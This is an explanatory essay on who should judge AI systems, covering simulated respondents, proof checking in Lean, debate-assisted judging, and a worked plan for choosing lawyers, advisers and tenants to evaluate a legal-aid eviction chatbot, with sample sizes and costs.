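score = 100 × (1 − distance from the prediction to the real shares / distance from an even split to the real shares).

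With two possible answers, the distance is the difference in percentage points. Suppose 70% of tenants would object to a reply. A prediction of an even split is 20 points off and scores 0. A prediction of 82% is 12 points off and scores 40. A prediction of 90% is also 20 points off, so it scores 0 even though it correctly predicts that most tenants would object.

The best model scored 40.8. Most scored below 20, and ten scored worse than an even split would have. The models date from early 2025 or earlier, and larger models generally scored higher, so current models probably do better. Giving a model more time to reason made little difference.

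The models were worse at predicting the answers of a particular group than those of the whole population. For five of the best models, the average drop was between 1.3 and 4.6 points. The drop was largest, at 9.9 points, for groups defined by how religious they are, and smallest for gender and age. Hu and colleagues had picked questions on which groups differed most, so the drop would probably be smaller on ordinary questions. But an evaluator most needs to know what each group thinks on the questions where groups differ most.

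Part of the difficulty comes from the training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant. A raw model learns to predict text by many people, so it has to allow for all their common opinions. The later training rewards the best reply and encourages the model to settle on one. Hu and colleagues compared 13 models before and after this training. It improved predictions by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed, but it helped less as disagreement grew and eventually made predictions worse. For a question with two answers, that happens when the split is closer than about 76% to 24%. The reply about housing vouchers divided voucher users 70 to 30, so the training would be expected to worsen predictions of their judgments.

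Hu and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which models portrayed members of a group as more alike than they are. The simulated patients in the medical trial were too similar to one another as well. An organisation that replaced its tenant panel with simulated tenants might therefore see a consensus that doesn't exist.

Better predictions would solve only part of the problem. Hu and colleagues warn that replacing people with simulations can take away marginalised communities' chance to influence decisions that affect them. With a perfect simulation, the legal aid organisation could learn how tenants would vote on whether the chatbot should mention withholding rent, but the tenants still wouldn't have voted. They also couldn't change their minds after hearing from the lawyer, or object that the organisation was asking the wrong question.

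### What a proof checker settles

Most people can't judge an advanced mathematical proof even with a good rubric, and hardly any specialists have time to check the longest ones. But mathematics has an unusually strong automatic judge in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem follows exactly as the code states it. People still have to check that the code states the theorem they care about.

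Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example of a theorem misstated in Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A programmer might state this for all "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. The statement is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept it as a meaningful statement but reject any attempted proof. A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a correct proof of it.

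Sometimes a paper's Lean code proves something other than the paper's main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. By Xena's count, the code for about 38 of 290 theorems does not state the paper's main result. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that Lean had checked the main theorem.

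Checking the statement can also be hard. Axiom, a company, wrote a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups that draws on more than 250,000 lines of code. Because the computer checks the proof, a person who wants to know what the theorem says only has to understand the definitions, which take up about 5,600 lines, or 2% of the code. Those lines still need an expert. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-written Lean code, carries a notice that people still need to verify whether its formal statements match the original papers.

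A five-member outside committee, chaired by the physicist David Gross, reviewed OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. The proof establishes that the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In an early statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explained that they were checking whether the proof's definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

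Their final check found a problem that Lean could not have detected. Douglas and colleagues report that the formal theorem OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was at first slightly too weak, because it didn't establish that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests and accepted the proof after it passed them. Lean had verified that the proof was valid, but people who knew the physics had to decide what a proof needed to show.

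The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the proof rests. That judgement applies a professional standard. Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether it credits earlier work fairly. Researchers' careers depend on credit, so they have a stake in that part of the review.

The committee also had to decide when to publish, which raised questions about its own independence. People who wanted to see the proof materials at once criticized it for withholding them while it checked them. Douglas and colleagues defend a short, fixed delay because it lets readers see a result together with an account of what it establishes. But they concede that the group applying such a rule shouldn't set it. On 25 November they released OpenAI's remaining material, marked as unassessed, and called for the physics community to agree on a policy.

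The same division of work applies to rubrics. In Wallach and colleagues' terms, the formal theorem is the systematised concept and Lean is part of the measurement instrument. Lean is far more reliable than an AI judge, but the committee's hardest question was about the concept. The legal aid organisation could use simple software to check a deadline that depends only on the type of notice and its date, once a lawyer had written the rule. The software couldn't determine whether the answer would help a frightened tenant.

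### Non-experts who judge with an AI's help

When no automatic check exists, an AI model can help a person judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, by Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), tested this with questions about stories that the human judges had not read. Two AI models with access to the story quoted from it to argue for opposite answers, and software marked which quotations were genuine. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time with a debate, compared with 60% without any help.

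In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, by contrast, having a chatbot did not help people choose the right level of care. Several differences between the two experiments could explain this. In the debates, a second model attacked each wrong answer, and the judge could rely on the genuine quotations. In the medical trial, participants had to supply the facts themselves and decide which of the chatbot's suggestions to believe, with nobody arguing the other side.

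The debate result may not extend to harder subjects. The judges could have understood the text but didn't have access to it, so a well-chosen quotation could tell them what they needed to know. A quotation from a proof about Yang–Mills theory would not help most people, because they lack the education to understand it. The models were also much weaker than today's, and a stronger model might argue better for the truth or for a plausible mistake.

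The legal aid organisation could run a small test of its own. A housing lawyer would first mark 50 of the chatbot's answers as right or wrong. Tenants would then judge the same answers, some with no help and others after reading an AI-written case for and against each answer, with links to the statute. If the tenants who had help agreed with the lawyer more often, the organisation could rely on them for more of the checking. It should look separately at the answers the lawyer marked wrong, because persuasive arguments might make tenants more confident without making them more accurate.

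### Capabilities that are getting harder to measure

Automatic checks cover some kinds of work much better than others, and AI companies can more easily improve what they can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress has sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can verify answers and so reward a model for correct ones during training. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way for other kinds of work. If so, the most impressive results come from the fields that least need human judges, and they are a poor guide to other fields.

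METR tried to look at both kinds of work in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, where Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes skilled people, then measures how long a task AI models can complete. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind its original measurements took people eight hours or less. METR needed longer tasks as models improved.

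Longer tasks are expensive to test on people. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks. The work would take 3,200 hours and easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of designing the tasks. Hiring crowd workers instead would not solve this, because most of them couldn't do the tasks.

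AI models have not yet taken over the parts of evaluation that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI judges are therefore least trustworthy on open-ended questions that have no proof checker, which is where evaluators would most like help.

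A housing lawyer can assess one of the tenant chatbot's replies in a few minutes, but an AI agent that handled a tenant's whole case would be much harder to judge. Over several months it might choose which defences to raise, negotiate with the landlord and decide when to settle. A lawyer would have to read the entire file to assess those choices, and even then could only estimate how the case would have gone if the agent had chosen differently.

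## How to choose the people for a given evaluation

The legal aid organisation can't put every question about its chatbot to everyone who might have a view. It needs to settle whom to ask about what, preferably before it sees any results that could tempt it to pick convenient judges. One workable order is:

1. Write down the decision that the evaluation will serve.
2. List the people who design the system, use it, are subject to it and pay for it.
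3. Sort each question into fact, professional standard, taste or acceptable harm.
4. Decide which ground for judging matters most for that question: competence, stake, independence or responsibility.
5. Assign people to define the standard, score the outputs or make the decision.
6. Fix how many people to ask and what to pay them.
7. Choose the rule for combining their ratings.
8. Plan how to record disagreement.
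9. Name who decides if the groups conflict.

### Starting from the decision

Suppose the organisation has to decide whether to offer the chatbot to tenants who have received an eviction notice. It can launch the chatbot fully, launch it but pass all questions about notices to a human adviser, or hold it back. It will launch fully only if housing lawyers find no dangerous error in 150 test answers and at least 80% of tenants choose a safe next step, by the right date, after reading the chatbot's advice.

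*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) includes a checklist compiled from 52 publications on evaluation practice. According to the checklist, evaluators should report which decisions the results will inform and what action each result would trigger. Without such a commitment, an organisation that has already paid for a chatbot can find a reason to call almost any score good enough.

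Writing the conditions down also shows how much meeting them would prove. If the lawyers find no dangerous errors in 150 answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 2% (a rule of thumb is to divide 3 by the number of answers). At that rate, 100 tenants would get dangerous advice over 5,000 conversations. Even a good chatbot that makes a dangerous error in only one answer out of 200 would fail the test 53% of the time. That is tolerable if a failure leads to a repair and a new test, but not if it ends the project.

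### Finding the people with a claim to be asked

Value sensitive design, an approach that brings people's values into the design of technology, separates direct stakeholders, who interact with a system, from indirect stakeholders, who rarely or never use it but are affected by it. The chatbot's direct stakeholders include tenants, housing advisers who type in questions for clients, and teenagers who translate for their parents. Its indirect stakeholders include tenants' children, landlords and court clerks. The vendor's engineers design the system, and a city grant pays for it.

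Lists of stakeholders easily grow too long to use. For *ECHO*, a method for anticipating the harms of an AI system, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) had GPT-4 list the stakeholders in medical diagnosis and in hiring. The model suggested so many that they cut each list to four. For diagnosis, they kept patients, marginalised groups of patients, the developer and the healthcare institution, which leaves out doctors and nurses unless the institution represents them. Cutting the list is unavoidable, but in value sensitive design, designers should explain why they leave a group out, and an evaluator can do that in a sentence or two.

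A well-known test from management research helps explain who usually gets chosen. Mitchell, Agle and Wood proposed in 1997 that managers pay attention to a stakeholder according to three attributes. Power is the ability to make the organisation do something, legitimacy is having a claim that others accept as proper, and urgency is having a claim that is important and can't wait. The city has power and legitimacy, and it gains urgency when the grant comes up for renewal. A tenant with a court hearing on Thursday has legitimacy and urgency but almost no power, so by this test the city comes first, even though the tenant could lose their home.

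The test describes reasonably well whom managers notice, but it is a poor rule for choosing judges because it favours people who already have influence. Some management scholars have also argued that urgency shouldn't help determine who counts as a stakeholder, and that moral legitimacy matters most. An evaluator can make better use of the test by looking for people with a strong claim and no power, whom the organisation will forget unless it reserves places for them. At the National Academies workshop, Alexandra Givens suggested advisory councils drawn from affected groups. With a standing council, the organisation also wouldn't have to find new tenants for every small question.

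A list of stakeholders can leave out people with the expertise an evaluation needs. In Kahn and Kohli's example, an evaluation of AI's carbon emissions, a list of the people affected would include environmental campaigners and people who live near data centres, but perhaps nobody trained to calculate emissions. They recommend noting which kinds of expertise an evaluation already has, looking for what is missing, and repeating this as the work goes on. The legal aid organisation has plenty of lawyers but probably lacks people who have tried to follow legal advice in their second language.

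### Matching questions to people

Asking whether a chatbot's answer to a tenant is safe to send combines several questions that need different judges. Checking the deadline in the answer requires legal knowledge, and judging whether the chatbot should have asked for the date on the notice requires practical experience. The tone is a matter of taste for the tenants who have to read the answer. Whether to mention withholding rent depends on what harm is acceptable, which is for people with a stake in the outcome and whoever is responsible for the chatbot to judge.

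Whether tenants understand an answer is a fact about them, though it is easily mistaken for a matter of opinion. Someone with no stake in the result therefore has to test it.

Sometimes one group can answer several kinds of question. *SPHERE* (Ma, Zhao et al., 2025) describes a test of AngleKindling, an AI tool that helps journalists find angles for stories. The 12 participants were professional journalists, so they were both experts and intended users. In another project, teachers evaluated an AI tutor meant for students, so the experts were not the intended users. The tenant chatbot is more like the tutor, because few housing lawyers share its users' recent experience of eviction.

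The organisation might divide the work like this:

| People | What they judge | Their part in the result |
|---|---|---|
| Three housing lawyers | Whether the law, dates and forms are right, and whether the chatbot should have asked for more facts | Score 150 answers, and can fail any answer for a dangerous error |
| Four housing advisers, who help tenants at a walk-in desk but are not lawyers | Whether a tenant could carry out the advice at the local court and housing office | Help write the test questions and flag unworkable advice |
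| 140 tenants who are fluent in English | What they would do next and by what date, and whether the tone is acceptable | Must reach the 80% condition |
| 60 tenants with limited English | The same, in whichever language they would use at home | Must reach the 80% condition separately |
| The vendor | Why an answer went wrong and what it would take to repair it | No vote |
| An outside evaluator, such as a university laboratory | Whether the test followed the plan | Recruits tenants, keeps the test questions from the vendor, and calculates and publishes the results |
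| The legal aid organisation and a panel of six tenants | Which remaining risks are acceptable | Both must agree to a launch |

The housing advisers know practical details that the lawyers may not, for example that the court's help desk closes at noon or that tenants give up on a certain form at page three. They are easy to overlook because they have neither a lawyer's credentials nor a tenant's stake.

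Tenants with limited English need their own places among the evaluators because nobody else can stand in for them. A bilingual lawyer can check whether a translation is accurate, but because she already knows that a "notice to quit" is about eviction, she may miss that a literal translation sounds as if it is about a job.

The vendor has no vote because it is selling the chatbot, but it should still be consulted. It may know straight away that a wrong deadline came from an outdated court form, which could save the lawyers from searching dozens of answers for a pattern. Landlords also have no vote on whether tenants understand an answer, but they can reasonably object if the chatbot misstates their obligations, and a lawyer can check whether they are right.

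NIST's *Appendix A*, part of a risk management framework from the US government's standards institute, recommends that the people who verify and validate an AI system ideally be different from those who test and evaluate it. A small organisation can apply the same principle by having one lawyer write the rubric and the others score with it. The scorers can't rely on remembering what she meant, so they will point out anything confusing.

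### How many people to ask

Suppose a share p of the tenants in a random sample of n people misread an answer. The 95% margin of error on that share is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n).

The 95% margin of error for a measured rate p is largest when p is 50%. With 30 tenants, it is then 1.96 × √(0.25/30), or about 18 percentage points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be between 32% and 68%. With 200 tenants, it is about 7 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many people, which is why panels rarely grow much beyond a few hundred.

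The margin matters less when the aim is to discover a problem than when it is to measure one. The table also gives the chance that at least one person on the panel will run into a problem that affects 10% of tenants, and the highest rate that remains plausible if nobody on the panel runs into it:

| Tenants on the panel | Margin of error at 50% | Chance of seeing a problem that affects 10% | Highest plausible rate if nobody has the problem |
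|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44 points | 41% | 45% |
| 12 | 28 points | 72% | 22% |
| 30 | 18 points | 96% | 10% |
| 60 | 13 points | Over 99% | 5% |
| 200 | 7 points | Over 99% | 1.5% |

Thirty people are therefore enough to find most of the common problems, but too few to estimate precisely how common they are. Ma and colleagues reviewed 39 papers that introduced systems built on language models, and only five had tested their systems with more than 30 participants. Many of the studies compared two systems or relied on interviews, so the table doesn't apply to them directly, but few could have given a precise estimate of how often people failed.

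A random sample of 200 tenants might contain only 20 with limited English, which would give their results a margin of error of 22 points. The organisation therefore recruits 60 of them, which reduces the margin to 13 points. If tenants with limited English make up a tenth of its clients and the organisation weights their answers accordingly, the overall margin rises only from 6.9 to 7.6 points.

More ratings are not the same as more raters. If 30 tenants each judge 20 answers, the organisation has 600 ratings, but a tenant who misunderstands one legal term will probably misunderstand it every time. If two ratings by the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the 600 ratings carry about as much information as

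600 / (1 + 19 × 0.2) = 125

independent ones. The margin is then about 9 points, not the 4 points that 600 separate people would give.

This arithmetic doesn't correct for asking the wrong people. Tantalaki and colleagues had 251 students, mostly in computer science and similar subjects, read short scenarios and choose up to two harms that a biased AI system might cause. The students answered on behalf of patients, job applicants, developers and institutions. In one scenario, 67% thought the developer's health and wellbeing would suffer, but the study didn't ask any developers in that role. Doubling the number of students would have made the 67% more precise but no more informative about developers. Tantalaki and colleagues recognise this and recommend recruiting people who hold each role.

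A partner organisation can often help find the right people. Ma and colleagues mention researchers who recruited through 7 Cups of Tea, an online support service, to test a training system for mental health counsellors. The legal aid organisation could recruit through a tenants' union and English classes as well as the waiting list at its own front desk.

### Paying people

The AngleKindling journalists received $30 for a session of up to an hour. Tenants could reasonably get the same, plus childcare and bus fare. Lawyers will cost more per hour, which is hard to avoid if the organisation has to hire them, but it should still pay tenants for their time. Payment must not depend on the verdict, and a tenant needs to know that criticising the chatbot won't affect her own case.

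The *Measure* function of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which covers testing, lists informed consent and compensation among the requirements for research with human subjects. Tenants who test a system are safer using a practice notice with invented details than their own case, because a landlord's lawyer could later ask for what they typed.

### Rules to settle before the first rating

Different kinds of questions within an evaluation need different rules for combining judgments. If a statute shows that a deadline is incorrect, the answer fails no matter how many people liked it. When two lawyers disagree over a professional standard, the third can break the tie. For matters of taste, averaging the tenants' ratings is fine.

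The 80% condition has to apply to each group of tenants separately. Suppose 90% of fluent tenants choose a safe next step but only 55% of tenants with limited English do. If tenants with limited English make up 10% of clients, the overall result is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 55%, or 86.5%. The chatbot would pass even though 45% of tenants with limited English, who most need a clear answer, did not choose a safe next step.

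Value sensitive design has a method for deciding how the chatbot should work, called value dams and flows. The organisation first removes any option to which a small share of stakeholders strongly objects (the dams), then favours the remaining options that many people like (the flows). If 8% of tenants strongly object to the chatbot keeping their questions, the organisation might drop that feature even though most tenants don't mind. This protects minorities from being outvoted, but it also lets a few people remove something useful, so the organisation should set the threshold in advance and not use the method to settle questions of fact.

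ECHO is a good example of setting the rule early. A harm counts if at least half of the people who read a scenario choose it, and if no harm reaches half, the most common ones count instead. Anyone can check whether the researchers followed that rule. The rule is fragile at this scale, though, because each scenario had only about 16 responses, which gives a margin of error of roughly 25 points. A harm that 53% chose and one that 47% chose could easily swap places with another 16 students.

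To record disagreement, the organisation should keep every rating, the reason for it and the rater's group, as well as the combined score. The checklist by Reuel and colleagues also includes reporting how evaluators recruited human judges, who the judges were, what they earned and how consistently they scored. Publishing all of this could identify people in a group as small as six tenants, so the organisation may have to publish the reasons without personal details.

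Finally, someone has to decide when the judges disagree. Kahn and Kohli suggest that an evaluator may defer to one kind of expertise or combine several, depending on the topic, but they leave open who should choose. For the chatbot, lawyers decide questions of law, and test results settle what tenants understand. The organisation and the tenant panel must both agree that the level of harm is acceptable before the chatbot launches. Either side can therefore block a chatbot that would have helped many people, and having no chatbot also harms tenants who can't reach an adviser. If the two sides can't agree, they could take the middle option and launch with an adviser handling every question about a notice.

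### An answer that lawyers approved and tenants misread

All 200 tenants read the same four answers on high-risk subjects and then say what they would do. One answer reads: "You have five business days to answer the complaint. If you do not answer, the court may rule against you." Both lawyers pass it because the deadline is right and a careful lawyer would give the same warning.

Of the 140 fluent tenants, 49 (35%) say they would phone or write to their landlord, as do 33 of the 60 with limited English (55%). They have read "answer the complaint" in its everyday sense. In law, an answer is a document the tenant files with the court, and a tenant who only phones her landlord could lose the case without a hearing.

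The lawyers judged whether the sentence was legally correct, and the test showed what tenants would do after reading it, so the two results don't conflict. The answer still fails because both groups of tenants fell well short of 80%.

The organisation asks two tenants and a housing adviser to rewrite it with a lawyer. They first write, "Fill in the court form called an Answer and hand it in at the courthouse by Tuesday. Calling your landlord does not count." The second lawyer objects that the last sentence might put people off negotiating, which often saves a tenancy, and that "Tuesday" is right only if the chatbot knows when the notice arrived. In the next version, the chatbot asks for that date first and ends with "You can also talk to your landlord, but you still have to hand in the form."

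New tenants have to read the new version, since the original 200 have probably learned what an "answer" is. If both groups pass, the conflict is resolved. If tenants with limited English still don't pass, the organisation can send their questions about notices to an adviser who speaks their language and launch the rest.

This worked because one answer could meet both the legal and the practical requirement. If the lawyers had insisted on "speak to a lawyer before doing anything" and the tenants had wanted it removed because they couldn't afford one, no rewrite would have satisfied both. The organisation and the tenant panel would then have to decide whether to include it.

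### What existing frameworks would have required

Four published frameworks are relevant to choosing evaluators, and they differ widely in whether following them would have revealed this misreading.

| Framework | What it is | Who has to take part | Numbers and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's Measure 1.3 | One item in a voluntary risk management framework | Internal experts who were not front-line developers, or independent assessors. Others as the organisation's risk tolerance requires | None |
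| SPHERE card | A short description of an evaluation, for planning or reporting it | Nobody in particular, but the evaluator states who did | No minimum, but the evaluator states how she checked that the results are reliable and valid |
| Evaluation Cards | A public record of test results, with a longer checklist behind it | Nobody in particular | The checklist includes a reason for the sample size and results for subgroups |
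| ECHO | A procedure for anticipating harms from scenarios | Human judges and an AI model, who need not belong to the groups they judge for | At least half must choose a harm, with a fallback if none reaches half |

Measure 1.3 comes closest to naming the right people. It lists domain experts, users, outsiders and affected communities, but an organisation has to consult them only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". The legal aid organisation could set itself a high risk tolerance, have a colleague from another department review the chatbot, and satisfy the wording without consulting a tenant. NIST's suggested actions go further. They include testing prototypes with end users early and continuously, and checking whether testers have an incentive to find problems. Under a separate item, people who take part in an evaluation should be representative of the relevant population.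 NIST is revising the framework, so the wording may change.

A SPHERE card would have made the absence of tenants obvious, though it would not have required including them either. The card covers what the evaluation tests, how, with whom, over what period, and how the evaluators checked their own methods. An organisation that had to write "three housing lawyers" under "who" for a product aimed at tenants might well question that choice. Ma and colleagues tried the card with two researchers, each the lead author of an earlier paper, and both then talked about adding a long-term study in real use, but two people are very weak evidence. Ma and colleagues also warn that evaluators may fill in the card just for show, as some practitioners have done with similar forms for documenting datasets.

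Reuel and colleagues made their cards optional because people have seldom filled in long forms. Software collects what is already public and shows readers what is missing, without giving a grade. Across 635 benchmarks, the median card was 10.7% complete, and the field for a link to a plan registered in advance was always empty. The public cards also leave out checklist steps that evaluators rarely publish. A reader could learn from a card that the chatbot's developer had reported its own score, but might not learn that no tenant had taken part.

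ECHO asks people to imagine harms before a system exists. It might have suggested that tenants with limited English would get worse service, which is a good reason to recruit them. But it probably wouldn't have revealed the problem with the word "answer", because that was found by watching tenants read a real sentence. Some students also chose violence as a harm in scenarios that contained none, which suggests that the categories confused them.

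None of the four covers who should prevail when the groups disagree, so an organisation that follows all of them still has to decide this itself.

### Cost, speed and smaller panels

A mid-sized charity could afford the full evaluation, but it would make no sense to repeat it for every change to the chatbot. If two lawyers spend five minutes on each of the 150 answers and the third settles 30 disputes, their work takes 27.5 hours and costs about $4,100 at $150 an hour. The tenants' fees come to $6,000, interpreters to perhaps $2,400, the advisers to $800 and the university laboratory to $8,000. The total is about $21,000, and recruiting the tenants could easily take a month or two.

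An evaluator can use four criteria to decide where a large panel is worth the money: how severe a harm is, how many people it could affect, whether it can be put right afterwards, and how likely it is. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (Raman, Chabot and Popken, 2025) takes these criteria from the practice of assessing businesses' effects on human rights. Giving a tenant the wrong eviction deadline is a severe error and often impossible to undo, so checking for it justifies the full panel. An irritating greeting affects everyone but does little damage, and the organisation can change it the next day, so five tenants are enough to judge it. Raman and colleagues add that an unlikely harm may still pose a substantial risk if the task is very common. A mistake in one answer out of a thousand matters more on a question that tenants ask every day than on one they ask twice a year.

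A small panel is also defensible when the aim is to find reasons not to launch. If 9 out of 12 tenants misread an answer, the true rate is very unlikely to be below 40%, and there is no point in paying another 188 people to confirm that the answer needs rewriting. But if none of the 12 misreads it, the true rate could still be as high as 22%, which is too uncertain for a launch. It therefore makes sense to start with one lawyer, 30 answers and a dozen tenants, at a cost of around $750, and repeat this until the obvious faults are gone, so that the large panel tests a version with some chance of passing.

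Changes to the underlying model call for a medium-sized test. The lawyers could rescore the answers that caused trouble before and score some new ones, and 30 new tenants could try the practice notice. That would catch a serious decline but miss a drop of a few points, so the organisation should still repeat the full test perhaps once a year. If a court changes a deadline, one lawyer can check the new rule and the vendor can correct the chatbot the same day, because the question is factual and waiting would leave tenants with the wrong date.

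Moving quickly is easier to justify when somebody can catch the mistakes. The organisation could start with 50 tenants and have a housing adviser read each reply before it goes out. Those tenants would get help months earlier and their questions could be used in later tests, but replies would be slower and checking them would take a good deal of the advisers' time. NIST recommends that organisations document any risk they decide not to measure, and why. For this pilot, the organisation might record that nobody has yet tested whether tenants can use the chatbot safely on their own, and that an adviser will check replies until somebody has.
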